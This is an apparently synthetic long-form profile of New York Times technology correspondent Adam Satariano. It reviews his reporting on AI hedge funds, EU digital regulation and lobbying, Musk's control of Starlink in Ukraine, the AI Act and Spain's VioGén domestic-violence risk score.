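# Adam Satariano: career and reporting of a New York Times technology correspondent in Europe

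## From Congressional Quarterly to Bloomberg, before 2018

Adam Satariano is an American journalist who covers technology for The New York Times from London. *Adam Satariano*, a one-line biography on the law and national security site Lawfare, describes him as a correspondent focused on digital policy, roughly the rules that governments write for technology companies. He joined the Times in 2018, after 11 years at the financial news company Bloomberg and an earlier job in Washington.

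A technology correspondent is a reporter who continuously covers the technology industry and its effects on everyone else. Most of the work is talking to people in and around companies, reading filings and draft laws, and reporting what is new. Davey Alba, a Bloomberg technology reporter who used to work at the Times, describes combining documents, sources and data analysis to show how decisions inside companies affect people's lives.

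A newspaper pays a columnist to argue, and readers expect the argument to be the columnist's own. A news reporter finds out what happened, asks the people involved, and reports their disagreements without settling them by personal taste. Readers can't tell the two apart by the byline, which names an article's author or authors and looks the same in both cases. Some people do both jobs at different times. Dave Lee, for example, was the BBC's Silicon Valley correspondent from 2015 to 2019 and has been Bloomberg's US technology columnist since early 2023.

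A reporter's subjects, sources and framing show what he paid attention to, but only a view he stated as his own would be evidence of what he believes. People who read a lot of one reporter tend to guess at his opinions, and the guess is usually weak. Someone who loved the software industry could write much the same run of articles about the harm it does, because of his beat, his editors' assignments and the week's news. A quotation expresses only the view of the person quoted. Framing, such as what goes in the first paragraph and which objection comes last, is a real choice, but reporters share it with their editors.

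Much of Satariano's reporting since 2018 has been about European law. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, amend the proposal and must both adopt the same text. If the law is a regulation, it binds people and companies in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own versions.

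### Washington and San Francisco

Satariano comes from the San Francisco Bay Area and graduated from the University of California, Santa Cruz. Adrienne Carter, then deputy business editor at the Times, gave these details in the note announcing his hiring, which Roush (2018) published in *NY Times hires Bloomberg’s Satariano to cover tech in Europe*.

In Washington, Satariano worked for Congressional Quarterly, a publisher that covers the US Congress in close detail. Roll Call's *Steve Gettinger*, a biography of a Congressional Quarterly editor, mentions the publisher's "hallmark vote studies". The Congressional Directory (2005) lists Satariano under Congressional Quarterly among journalists entitled to enter the press galleries, so he was working there by July 2005.

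Satariano started at Bloomberg in about 2007, counting back 11 years from Carter's note. He worked in San Francisco, where he first covered beats that included the environment and the entertainment business, and later covered Silicon Valley. Other publications also ran some of his articles from those years, and The Japan Times' author page, *Adam Satariano*, gives dates for several of them.

The two earliest articles, from 2009, are about video games. The January article is about older people playing Nintendo's Wii for exercise. It opens with Blanche Betten, a 76-year-old retired restaurant owner, knocking down an 85-year-old war veteran, presumably in a boxing game. The March article, a business story, reported that game publishers wanted Sony to cut the price of its PlayStation 3 and might move development money to the Wii if it refused. Publishers had leverage because people buy a console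 for its games, and publishers invest where they expect the most buyers.

By December 2013 he was writing about apps. In an article that month, he described Christmas Day as the app industry's Black Friday and predicted a download record, opening with Disney's choice of a release date for the iPad version of Club Penguin, an online game for children. In July 2014 he reported, citing people with knowledge of the plans, that the largest record labels were close to taking a stake in SoundCloud, a music streaming start-up, in exchange for agreeing not to sue it for copyright violations. Business reporters often use unnamed sources for unsigned deals, and readers have to trust the reporter and editors to have judged those sources well.

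According to Carter's note, Apple was a main subject of Satariano's reporting, both while iPhone sales were growing fast and during the transition after co-founder Steve Jobs, who died in 2011. One example appears on *Adam Satariano*, his author page at BenefitsPRO, a trade site about employee benefits. In February 2014, he and Tim Culpan reported that Apple had found labor violations among its suppliers, including underage workers and abuses of migrant workers whom recruiters had lured into the factories. The basic facts are hard to dispute because Apple uncovered the violations itself, but the reporting was limited to what the company's own checks had found.

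The same page has an August 2014 article on employers who bought or subsidized fitness trackers for their staff in the hope of lowering health costs. The headline, "Wear this so HR knows you're losing weight", is less neutral than the summary under it. In February 2015 Satariano and Eric Newcomer wrote about a start-up that measured other start-ups. Venture capitalists had put $48.3 billion into young US companies the year before, the most since the boom of 2000. According to Carter, Satariano also covered the "flameouts" of well-known start-ups, and daily fantasy sports, in which players pay to enter imaginary teams in short contests.

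He moved to London in 2016 to cover European technology for Bloomberg. That July, The Japan Times ran his article explaining why SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, was paying ¥3.3 trillion for Arm, a British company whose processor designs are in nearly every smartphone. The article opened by describing what those processors do when someone plays a game or posts to Facebook.

### Hedge funds that traded with AI

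Satariano's most detailed reporting on AI before he joined the Times was *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017), which he wrote for Bloomberg with Nishant Kumar, who covered hedge funds. Hedge funds are private investment funds for large or wealthy clients that can trade more freely than ordinary funds and usually charge higher fees. The article covers Man Group, a London firm that then managed about $96 billion, and especially AHL, its computer-driven trading unit.

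Computer-run funds had traded by formula for years, using code that stayed the same until a person rewrote it. The systems at AHL used machine learning, so they adjusted themselves as data came in. Engineers first set the legal and risk rules, along with limits on how much money the system could put at risk, which kinds of asset it could trade and how much volatility it could accept. Within those limits, the software searched past data for patterns and estimated how likely different market moves were. It then worked out the best position to hold and checked it against broader market trends and the cost of the trade before going ahead. The fastest systems traded several times a day, while others held a position for two weeks or more.

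Satariano and Kumar also described two ways of training such software. They loosely defined deep learning as algorithms searching historical records for patterns that predict prices, though the term normally refers to neural networks with many layers, whatever they are looking for. In reinforcement learning, the system adjusts according to which of its actions succeed. Researchers also penalized the software, for instance when it produced strategies too similar to ones that people already used. Other parts of Man and other firms in the industry used AI to find the fastest way to execute a trade, to bet on market momentum, and to scan press releases and financial reports for words that might move a share price.

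The story focuses on a trading system that did very well in simulations in about 2012, but whose trades AHL's engineers couldn't explain. Man normally moved its most promising ideas from testing to real money within weeks, but it held this one back. Luke Ellis, who was on the executive committee at the time and later became chief executive, worried about what the firm would tell clients when the system lost their money, as it eventually would. In 2014 a portfolio manager, Nick Granger, let it trade a small sum from a portfolio he ran, and he added more each time it made a profit.

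By 2015, according to the article, AI was contributing roughly half the profits of AHL Dimension, one of Man's biggest funds, while controlling only a small part of its assets. That share depends on how the rest of the fund did, so even a modest gain from AI could make up half the profits in a poor year. Man declined to comment on fund performance. The fund's overall return is easier to interpret. It gained almost 15 percent in the three years through June 2017, or a little under 5 percent a year, which was nearly double the industry average. An index of 12 funds that used AI had done slightly better than hedge funds in general but had failed to beat the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, since 2011.

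Satariano and Kumar also recounted a story that they said Man's executives love to tell. In August 2015, worries about China's economy set off a selloff. Man's system had bet on a fall and made money. After US markets had dropped about 3 percent, it started buying, because earlier selloffs of that kind had ended in recoveries. Granger's point was that nobody had told it to buy on dips. The story is weak evidence that the method works, because it covers one good day picked by the people who sell the fund.

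Their sources disagreed, often within the same firm. Anthony Ledford, AHL's chief scientist, thought that much of the hype came from marketing, and said that the hardest part was finding any signal in very noisy data. Adam Duncan of Cambridge Associates, which advises investors on funds, saw only "enhanced statistical techniques". Jeff Tarrant, who ran the investment firm Protégé Partners, expected mass unemployment in asset management within several years. He counted Man among the firms at risk, since newer AI funds charged about half the usual fees. Granger expected people to move to more valuable tasks instead, and the two reporters did not take a side.

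They made some judgments of their own, calling the returns so far "hardly inspiring" and writing that nobody could just pour in data and expect money to come out. A columnist could have written either line, but they supported the first with index figures and the second with Man employees' complaints that the software often rediscovered known ideas or made predictions that failed in live trading. It isn't clear from either line whether Satariano thinks AI should run people's pensions.

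The article lists worries about safety more than it assesses them. Satariano and Kumar recalled the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and some share prices fell to a penny within minutes, although no single cause explains it. Stephen Roberts, a machine learning professor at an Oxford institute that Man Group helped to fund, told them that there were no answers yet on policy and legislation. Some researchers wanted a review body for AI like the one that approves drugs in the United States. As precautions, Man had a person check unusual trades before they went through, and its engineers had a tool for working out afterwards why the system had made certain decisions. The tool might have eased Ellis's original worry about clients, but the article gives no example of what it found.

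Ledford had been just as unimpressed in Daily Herald's *AI trader?*, a Bloomberg story from early 2017 about Sentient, a San Francisco start-up that let software control all of its trading. He said that when he asked people how many hundreds of millions of dollars they were trading this way, many had little to report. Bloomberg's *AI Hedge Fund Is Said to Liquidate After Less Than Two Years*, by other reporters, reported that Sentient's fund had managed less than $100 million, gained 4 percent in 2017 and made nothing in 2018 before its managers decided to close it. According to the same story, the AI fund index gained an average of 10.5 percent a year from 2011 until 2018. Those returns could still be "hardly inspiring", because US shares had risen faster.

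In July 2025, Man Group's Boston unit was using a system that produces trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on historical data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025). Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* adds that the firm had approved several dozen of its signals for live trading, under human oversight. In Satariano and Kumar's earlier account, the software searched for patterns while engineers built the systems around it, but by 2025 the software was also doing some of the engineers' work.

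### Privacy and technology addiction

Also in 2017, Satariano reported on a video of himself. Someone had filmed him typing furiously on his phone on a train, and SubwayCreatures, a popular Instagram account, briefly featured the video. He tried to get it deleted. In *I Was Ridiculed on Instagram. Here’s What I Learned*, an episode of Bloomberg's podcast Decrypted, Satariano and Ito (2017) tracked down the man behind the account and asked how online privacy was changing.

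Of his Bloomberg pieces, this is the one where a reader might most expect an opinion, since he was the injured party. He and his co-host, Aki Ito, asked whether people want internet companies to become "the editors of our digital lives". That's a slightly awkward question for someone who has just asked for a video to come down, because a company that can remove an embarrassing clip on request can remove other things too. The experience clearly steered his attention toward the subject, but it is weak evidence of how much he thinks platforms should delete.

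His article on technology addiction, written with Selina Wang, came out on February 5, 2018, and TechCentral, a South African news site, carried it at length. It described people in Silicon Valley trying to cut down on their own industry's products. Some Google employees used a browser tool that hid new e-mail and locked them out of their messages for set periods. Tony Fadell, who helped create the iPhone, kept screen-free Sundays at home and used a device called Circle to limit his family's time online. He wanted Apple and Google to show people how long they spent in each app, and argued that the companies already had the data. Apple released such a feature, Screen Time, later that year.

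The evidence of harm was weaker than the examples. Satariano and Wang wrote of a growing body of evidence and cited a report that teenagers who spend more time online are less happy. That is a correlation, and unhappy teenagers may go online more. The other study they cited found that people felt worse after passively scrolling through posts. It is more telling, partly because Facebook's own researchers did it.

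The two reporters were more careful in reporting that the wife of Luca Maestri, then Apple's chief financial officer, had decided to use Circle to limit their children's use of devices. They attributed this to a magazine's write-up of another journalist's interview with Maestri, and named both the magazine and the interviewer. They added that it was unclear whether the couple still used Circle and that Apple declined to comment.

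TechCentral presented the article as being about a Silicon Valley trend of "shunning technology". On the same day, BenefitsPRO ran it under the headline "More tech companies encouraging breaks from technology", which suggests a story about considerate employers. A reader judging Satariano's attitude by the headline would have reached a different conclusion from each. A month later, on March 7, the Times announced that it had hired him.

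## European technology policy and war reporting from London, 2018 to 2023

In the March 7, 2018, hiring note that Roush published, Adrienne Carter also explained why the Times wanted a technology correspondent in London. Carter wrote that Europe was "setting the regulatory pace" with its privacy rules and antitrust rulings, and that other countries increasingly saw it as a policy model. Carter called the region a hotbed for AI, 5G mobile networks and cybersecurity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, began to apply eleven weeks later.

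### The rules on the beat

Antitrust law and the GDPR already existed when Satariano started. The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2020, and both became law in 2022. The AI Act came later. The fines below are percentages of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

| Rules | Who must comply | Main demands | Who enforces them | Maximum fine |
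| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antitrust | Any company doing business in the EU | No cartels, and no abuse of a dominant position | The Commission and national competition authorities | 10% |
| GDPR | Any organization in the EU that handles personal data, and foreign ones that sell to people there or track them | Have a legal basis such as consent, collect no more than necessary, let people see and delete their data | National data protection authorities | 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher |
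| DMA | "Gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the Commission designates | Don't favor your own products, let users remove pre-installed apps, give business users their data | The Commission | 10%, or 20% for repeat offenses |
| DSA | Online services that carry other people's content, with extra duties above 45 million EU users | Act on reports of illegal content, explain removals; the largest must also assess and reduce wider risks | National regulators, and the Commission for the largest services | 6% |

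As Carter said, the GDPR had influence abroad, partly because foreign governments copied it. Time reported that international companies also found it cheaper to follow the European rules everywhere than to run a separate system for Europe. Enforcement was weaker than this influence suggested. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main European office takes the lead, so Ireland, which hosts Google, Facebook and Apple, ended up with many of the biggest cases.

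### Why the Commission changed tactics

By the summer of 2020, EU officials had decided that fining companies after the fact wasn't changing their behavior. Satariano wrote about this on July 30 in "'This Is a New Phase': Europe Shifts Tactics to Limit Tech's Power". The title quotes Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president. The article also quoted William Kovacic, an antitrust scholar and former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (GW Law, 2020).

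ETCentric's summary of the article, *European Union Adopts New Strategy to Contain Tech Firms* (2020), gives the reasoning. Over several years of cases, the Commission had fined Google about €8.25 billion ($9.7 billion), or about 6 percent of its annual revenue of $160 billion. The delay probably mattered more than the amount. Each case took years, which gave Google time to secure its position in search, online advertising and phone software, and a larger fine wouldn't bring back competitors that had already closed.

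The new idea was to treat large platforms more like banks or telephone companies, with rules set in advance. In an antitrust case, the Commission has to define a market, then prove that the company dominates it and has abused that dominance. If a law bans Amazon or Apple from favoring their own products in their own stores, the Commission only has to show that they did so. The DMA eventually included that ban.

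The article included an objection from Christian Borggreen of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, who said that the EU should try to lead in innovation and "not just in tech regulation". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made more specific objections. Its paper *On the Rise* points out that Walmart has long sold its own brands next to other companies' products, so it isn't obvious why Amazon shouldn't. I think the answer depends on whether merchants can sell elsewhere.

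The Commission's inquiry into Amazon also went beyond store brands and examined how the company used data from independent merchants to improve its own competing products. Another CSIS paper, *The Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act*, reports a worry that strict duties for large platforms would push illegal content onto smaller ones, which have fewer resources to deal with it. The DSA is open to that objection, since its heaviest duties apply only to the largest services.

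In 2020, Vestager thought the new rules could become law within a year, but it took two years. Gatekeepers then had until March 2024 to comply with the Digital Markets Act, and the first fines under it came in 2025.

### Lobbying in Brussels

On December 14, 2020, the day before the Commission published its drafts, Satariano and Stevis-Gridneff (2020), the Times's Brussels correspondent, reported on the companies' campaign against the legislation in *Big Tech Turns Its Lobbyists Loose on Europe, Alarming Regulators*. The article described a leaked Google document, which the company confirmed was real, with plans for weakening the legislation. Google, Facebook and Microsoft had hired former officials and consulting firms and paid for think tanks and academic work that might help their case. The companies were worried partly because other countries might copy the rules, which was also one of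 Carter's reasons for creating the job.

The leak had already embarrassed Google. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of its parent company, apologized to Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of industry, according to Reuters' *Google CEO apologises for document*. NDTV reported that Breton told Pichai the internet couldn't remain a "Wild West".

Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft together spent about €20 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2019, according to the New Statesman, citing the EU's Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare their budgets. That is very little for five of the world's richest companies, and Satariano and Stevis-Gridneff noted that spending was far higher in the United States. However, the growth in Brussels spending alarmed officials. Pearson (2021), in *Transparency International EU report on big tech lobbying in Brussels*, reports that Google's in-house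 Brussels budget had risen 360 percent since 2014 and that three of Facebook's five registered lobbyists had come almost directly from EU institutions.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) counted 612 companies and associations across the industry that together spent at least €97 million a year on EU lobbying. Ten companies accounted for almost a third of that. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its wording deserves some caution, but its totals are probably too low, if anything. Pearson found that the five largest companies also paid 26 consultancies and law firms between €3 million and nearly €8 million a year, which their in-house figures don't automatically include.

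The digital industry's spending on EU lobbying has kept rising, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025). The lower figure in *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) doesn't show a decline, because it comes from a narrower study. That study covered only companies and associations spending more than €1 million a year, according to Daniel Freund's *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026). The five companies from the 2019 count spent more than €35 million in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*.

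The lobbying didn't stop either law, though it may have changed the details. Global Witness, a campaign group on the other side, quoted the article's line about a "Washingtonization of Brussels", introducing it with "As the New York Times put it". But the reporters had attributed that belief to EU officials in the same sentence, so anyone who read the line only on the campaign's page could easily mistake the officials' complaint for the reporters' own view.

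### Migrants at the border and a minister at war

In 2021 Belarus let thousands of people, many of them from Iraq, fly in and then steered them toward its borders with Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. On November 26, The Japan Times ran Satariano's article on Facebook's part in the crisis. According to the article's summary, social media made the crisis worse and helped smugglers profit from people desperate to reach Europe. The subject was close to his policy beat because the EU's Digital Services Act, then a draft, was meant to make platforms deal with illegal offers and false information of this kind.

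Satariano's profile of Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, appeared on March 15, 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. The headline described Fedorov as "shaming Apple and texting Elon Musk". He publicly pressed technology companies to cut off Russia and help Ukraine. It is hard to say how much this pressure achieved, since many Western companies were leaving Russia anyway. His request to Musk had a much clearer result. On February 26 Fedorov asked him for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and the first terminals arrived two days later.

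Fedorov later became defense minister. The New York Sun's *In the Game of Drones* credits him with getting Starlink to cut off Russian troops' access in February 2026.

### Musk's control of Starlink

By the summer of 2023 Ukraine's army depended on Starlink, and Satariano worked on a Times investigation into how much power this gave Elon Musk. The Japan Times ran it on August 1. Starlink needs thousands of satellites to provide a continuous connection because they fly low, so each one covers a small area and passes overhead quickly. The company can also use software to control where terminals work, so a government that buys them doesn't fully control them.

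*How Elon Musk Dominated the Night Sky*, the project's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, lists the main findings. Starlink had more than 4,000 satellites, over half of all active satellites in orbit, four years after its first launches. Musk alone could decide to shut off a customer or a country, and no company or government had come close to building an equivalent. The project was a finalist for technology reporting by a large newsroom. The entry's claim to be the "first definitive exploration" of the subject reads like a newsroom's pitch to a jury, but outsiders can check the satellite count.

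The investigation also reported that Musk had restricted access to Starlink several times during the war. According to a passage quoted in The Verge Today's *The guy who runs Twitter is worrying military leaders across the globe*, he had refused a Ukrainian request to turn on the service near Crimea, which Russia occupies.

In early September, CNN and The Washington Post reported a more dramatic version from Walter Isaacson's new biography of Musk, in which Musk ordered engineers to turn coverage off during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to enable it. Isaacson conceded the point, and both outlets corrected their stories (Snopes, 2023). The corrections did not affect the Times's August account, which had described a refusal.

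Musk defended the refusal by saying that US sanctions barred service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have turned it on if President Biden had ordered him to. Snopes asked the Treasury whether the sanctions had that effect but had not received an answer when it published. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Zelensky, replied to Musk that civilians and children were dying as a result of the refusal.

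In Washington, officials questioned why the choice had been Musk's at all. Senator Jack Reed said that no private citizen could "have the last word" on national security, Fortune (2023) reported, although his committee did not open a formal investigation at that point. Copp (2023), in *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?*, reported that the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, was asking whether future contracts should specify that the military may use what it buys in war. Both men were reacting to the biography, so little of the political response can be credited to the Times investigation.

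Later reporting again strengthened the case against Musk. In July 2025 Reuters reported that he had ordered a cut in coverage in September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking territory. The story, carried in Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service* (2025), cited three people familiar with the order and named Kherson, north of the Black Sea, among the affected areas. Drones lost their connections and artillery units lost help with aiming, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without saying what was wrong with it, USAfrica (2025) noted. If Reuters is right, Musk did cut service during a Ukrainian operation, though not the operation described in Isaacson's book.

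In October 2026, Ukrainian forces began losing contact with drones flying as slowly as 110 kilometers an hour, according to UNITED24 Media's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine Starlink Slowdown Despite Saying US Military Controls Limits*. Musk said the limits applied to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, and that the US government controlled it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said nobody in the government had asked for a change. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered it himself. On October 26, Cook (2026) wrote in *Zelensky adviser slams Musk over claims Ukraine violated Starlink terms* that it was still unclear who was responsible, and that Ukraine had no real alternative to either network.

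## Reporting on AI rules and AI harms, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, while Satariano was reporting on Starlink, EU lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems based on how risky their use is. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

### The AI Act

The law bans a few uses of AI outright, including social scoring, most emotion recognition at work, and the use of biometric data to sort people by race or sexual orientation. Police may not use a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime.

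High-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, credit or policing, are legal, but the companies that make them must test and document them, keep logs, and design them so that a person can step in. The rule for chatbots and deepfakes is lighter: people must be told that they are dealing with a machine or something it made. There are no new duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

ChatGPT didn't fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem or sort job applications. Parliament therefore wanted requirements for the models themselves. France led the opposition and favored self-regulation by developers, according to Michigan Public's *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023), an Associated Press story. Deutsch (2023), in *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT*, lists Germany as another opponent and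 names two start-ups that Europe wanted to protect, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, follow EU copyright law and summarize the training material, with lighter rules for open-source models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also look for dangers, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The final text presumes such a risk once training takes more than 10^25 calculations.

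Police use of live facial recognition was even harder to settle. Parliament had voted for a complete ban in public places, but national governments wanted exceptions. The first session lasted 22 hours, and some negotiators dozed off while others argued about face scanning, Deutsch reported. They met again on Friday, December 8, and Commissioner Thierry Breton announced a deal just before midnight. Police may scan faces live only for listed purposes, such as finding suspects in serious crimes or preventing a terrorist attack.

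The deal was part of Satariano's beat, and he reported it for the Times. Much of the coverage elsewhere focused on Europe being first. The Associated Press called these the world's first comprehensive AI rules, while Deutsch more carefully called them the first firm guardrails outside Asia.

Industry lobbyists and digital-rights groups both disliked the result, as Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank funded partly by large technology companies, said that lawmakers should have waited until they understood what they were regulating. The Computer & Communications Industry Association predicted that AI companies would leave Europe. The consumer organization BEUC complained that virtual assistants would stay "basically unregulated". European Digital Rights objected that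 the EU was making live facial recognition legal for the first time. This objection is a little harsh because the law also restricts the technology, but police can cite the law's list of permitted purposes to justify using it.

The industry association and rights groups disagreed most directly about a clause that lets developers show that their systems aren't high-risk, even when the use is on the law's list of high-risk uses. The association welcomed the clause, and rights groups called it a loophole. Under the 2024 text, developers make this judgment themselves and must document it, so oversight depends heavily on whether regulators read those records.

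The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, and it entered into force on August 1. Its requirements were to apply in stages, though the EU later postponed those for high-risk systems. The largest fines are €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

### A risk score for domestic violence

In 2024 Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré investigated VioGén, the Spanish system that scores the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. VioGén gave Lobna Hemid a low score, and her husband later murdered her, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI.

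VioGén has been running since July 2007. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. By January 2025 it had produced more than 7.1 million assessments for over 831,500 women, according to the Spanish Interior Ministry order that contains the current rules, *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

When a woman reports her partner or former partner, police officers fill in a form with 35 items covering the violence, the man's mental health and access to weapons, and whether the woman is leaving him. Under the rules, officers should check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, and mark as few items as possible "not known".

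The calculation is simple, as Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) explains. Each item that applies adds a fixed number of points:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₅x₃₅

Here x is 1 if officers mark an item as present and 0 if they don't, and w is the item's weight. For an earlier version of the form, the developers followed 3,907 women who had reported violence in the fall of 2015 and looked at which items were associated with new attacks by the end of April 2016. They built the model on 60 percent of the cases and tested it on the rest. They identified 13 items as warning signs of homicide, such as death threats and extreme jealousy, and doubled most of their weights.

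The developers then had to set the cutoffs between risk levels. They wanted few dangerous cases to end up at the lowest level and most of the serious ones to score above medium. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available to protect them, so the cutoffs partly reflect how many police officers Spain has.

The table combines the cutoffs for that earlier form with the distribution of cases in 2021, both from Eticas. The intervals applied before the overhaul, according to Eticas and to Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues at two Valencian universities.

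| Level | Score | Share of active cases, 2021 | Police reassess within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unappreciated (negligible) | 0 to 9.4 | 45.30% | 90 days |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 41.82% | 60 days |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 12.02% | 30 days |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 0.83% | 7 days |
| Extreme | Above 45.3 | 0.02% | 72 hours |

The risk level also determines what protection a woman gets. A woman at extreme risk gets police protection around the clock, and one at high risk may get an escort, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025). Judges also see the result but make their own decisions about restraining orders.

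Officers can raise the level if they know something that the form doesn't cover, but they can't lower it. A 2014 study found that they left the level unchanged 95 percent of the time. Eticas, which works on the social effects of technology, concluded that officers were letting the software decide. But they may instead have had little to add, since they had just filled in the form. The figure is consistent with both explanations, and it predates the current form. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there were no good answers yet about how police and others use the score.

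### Deaths, audits and the ministry's defense

Since 2007, 247 women have been killed after VioGén assessed them, according to the AI Incident Database. A review of 98 homicides found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk.

The algorithm did better than this suggests. In 2021, 87 percent of active cases were at the two levels below medium, so a score with no predictive value would have put about 85 of the 98 women there. By this comparison, women at medium risk or above were about five times as likely to die as the others, even though they had more protection. The comparison is rough because the years don't match and the 98 cases may not be typical. More than half of the 98 women were still at the levels that police check least often.

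Killings are also very rare, at roughly 3 per 10,000 women in the system. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a University of Valencia review she coordinated, warns that predicting such rare events always produces a great many false alarms. Most victims never get a score. Eticas counted 475 women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén, and only 126 of them had reported the man.

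Martínez Garay's team finished most of its work in November 2022, so it wasn't responding to the Times. The team found the ministry's claim that VioGén reduces repeat violence consistent with the available data. The great majority of women rated low risk did not suffer another attack. Many women rated high risk didn't either, which could mean false alarms, successful protection or some of both. The team also found signs that women born outside Spain were getting weaker protection, though it stressed that it had little data.

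Eticas had even less data and relied partly on interviews with 31 women. More than 80 percent described problems with the questionnaire, and 35 percent said nobody had told them their risk level. One thought the score set the distance of a restraining order in meters. Eticas found the women through a survivors' network, so its percentages may not hold for Spain as a whole. The individual accounts are more useful. An immigrant told Eticas that police had refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country, so they never filled in the form that VioGén uses to assess risk. She reported the man in another city, where VioGén rated her at high risk.

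Juan José López-Ossorio, the ministry's head of gender violence research, told the BBC that once a woman is under police protection, further violence is much less likely. He dismissed the Eticas audit because it didn't use VioGén's data. But Eticas had offered to do a free, confidential internal audit in 2018, and the ministry never accepted. López-Ossorio also worried that an outside audit could endanger the women whose cases are on record. Martínez Garay responds that Catalonia already publishes anonymized data from RisCanvi, its tool for estimating whether prisoners will reoffend, without compromising anyone's privacy.

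Whether VioGén legally counts as AI is uncertain. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes police systems that, like VioGén, estimate a person's risk of becoming a crime victim. But according to the ministry's rules, VioGén does not learn as it runs and its cutoffs stay fixed, so Martínez Garay's team concluded that it falls outside the Act's definition of AI. That reasoning is open to doubt because the Act says only that an AI system "may" adapt after deployment. However, the Act also excludes software that merely follows rules written by people.

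### How much the article changed

Spain's secretary of state for security signed the new VioGén rules on January 15, 2025. StopVAW's *Spain* (2025), a short summary of the changes, cites an article by Satariano and Toll dated January 17. The article's headline was "Spain Overhauls Domestic Violence System After Criticism", and its summary line, as listed by the media database Prowly, adds that a Times investigation had identified flaws the year before. The wording is accurate, but a reader could easily take "after" to mean that the criticism caused the overhaul.

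The Times investigation can't have caused the biggest change, the replacement of the old computer platform. According to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025), officials had concluded in 2023 that the platform could not take any more modifications and had decided to replace it. The new platform, VioGén 2, came into use in October 2024. Spain in English's *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025) wrongly dates the investigation to 2023, which makes its influence on the replacement look more plausible than it is.

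The government was already under pressure at home. In December 2023, when the year's murders had reached 55, compared with 49 in all of 2022, the interior and equality ministers defended VioGén but promised to review the criteria for declaring a case inactive, as La Marea reported in *Marlaska y Redondo defienden el actual sistema de protección a víctimas* (2023). The ministry issued new criteria in 2024.

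The article more plausibly contributed to the end of the "unappreciated" level. According to the order, the name seemed to deny a risk, when some women assigned that level later suffered serious attacks. The finding about the 55 women supports the same criticism. But Eticas had complained in 2022 that low scores left women vulnerable, so the Times was at most one influence among several.

Dropping the "unappreciated" level also shortened the wait for reassessment for only some women. The ministry divided the new "low" level in two. Police reassess a woman within 60 days if a court measure is in force, and within 90 days, the same limit as the old level, if there isn't one. In Navarre, 791 of 1,956 active cases were "unappreciated" in February 2025. Restraining orders were in force in 1,626 of the 1,956, so at least 461 of the 791 had one.

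The ministry also added new risk indicators, recalibrated the formula and connected VioGén to prison and court databases. Officers must now wait longer before reassessing the women in most danger, so that their risk level doesn't drop too quickly. Officers still can't lower a score themselves. The new rules took effect in the summer of 2025, when the workload was growing. Police had monitored 101,962 cases in 2024, 22.3 percent more than the year before, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*.

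In January 2025, when the new platform was in use, a woman named Lina reported her former partner to police in Benalmádena, on Spain's south coast. VioGén rated her at medium risk, which gave an officer 30 days to follow up instead of the week allowed for high risk. A court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner. Nobody can know whether a visit would have saved her.

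### Fake presenters, Mistral and Saudi Arabia

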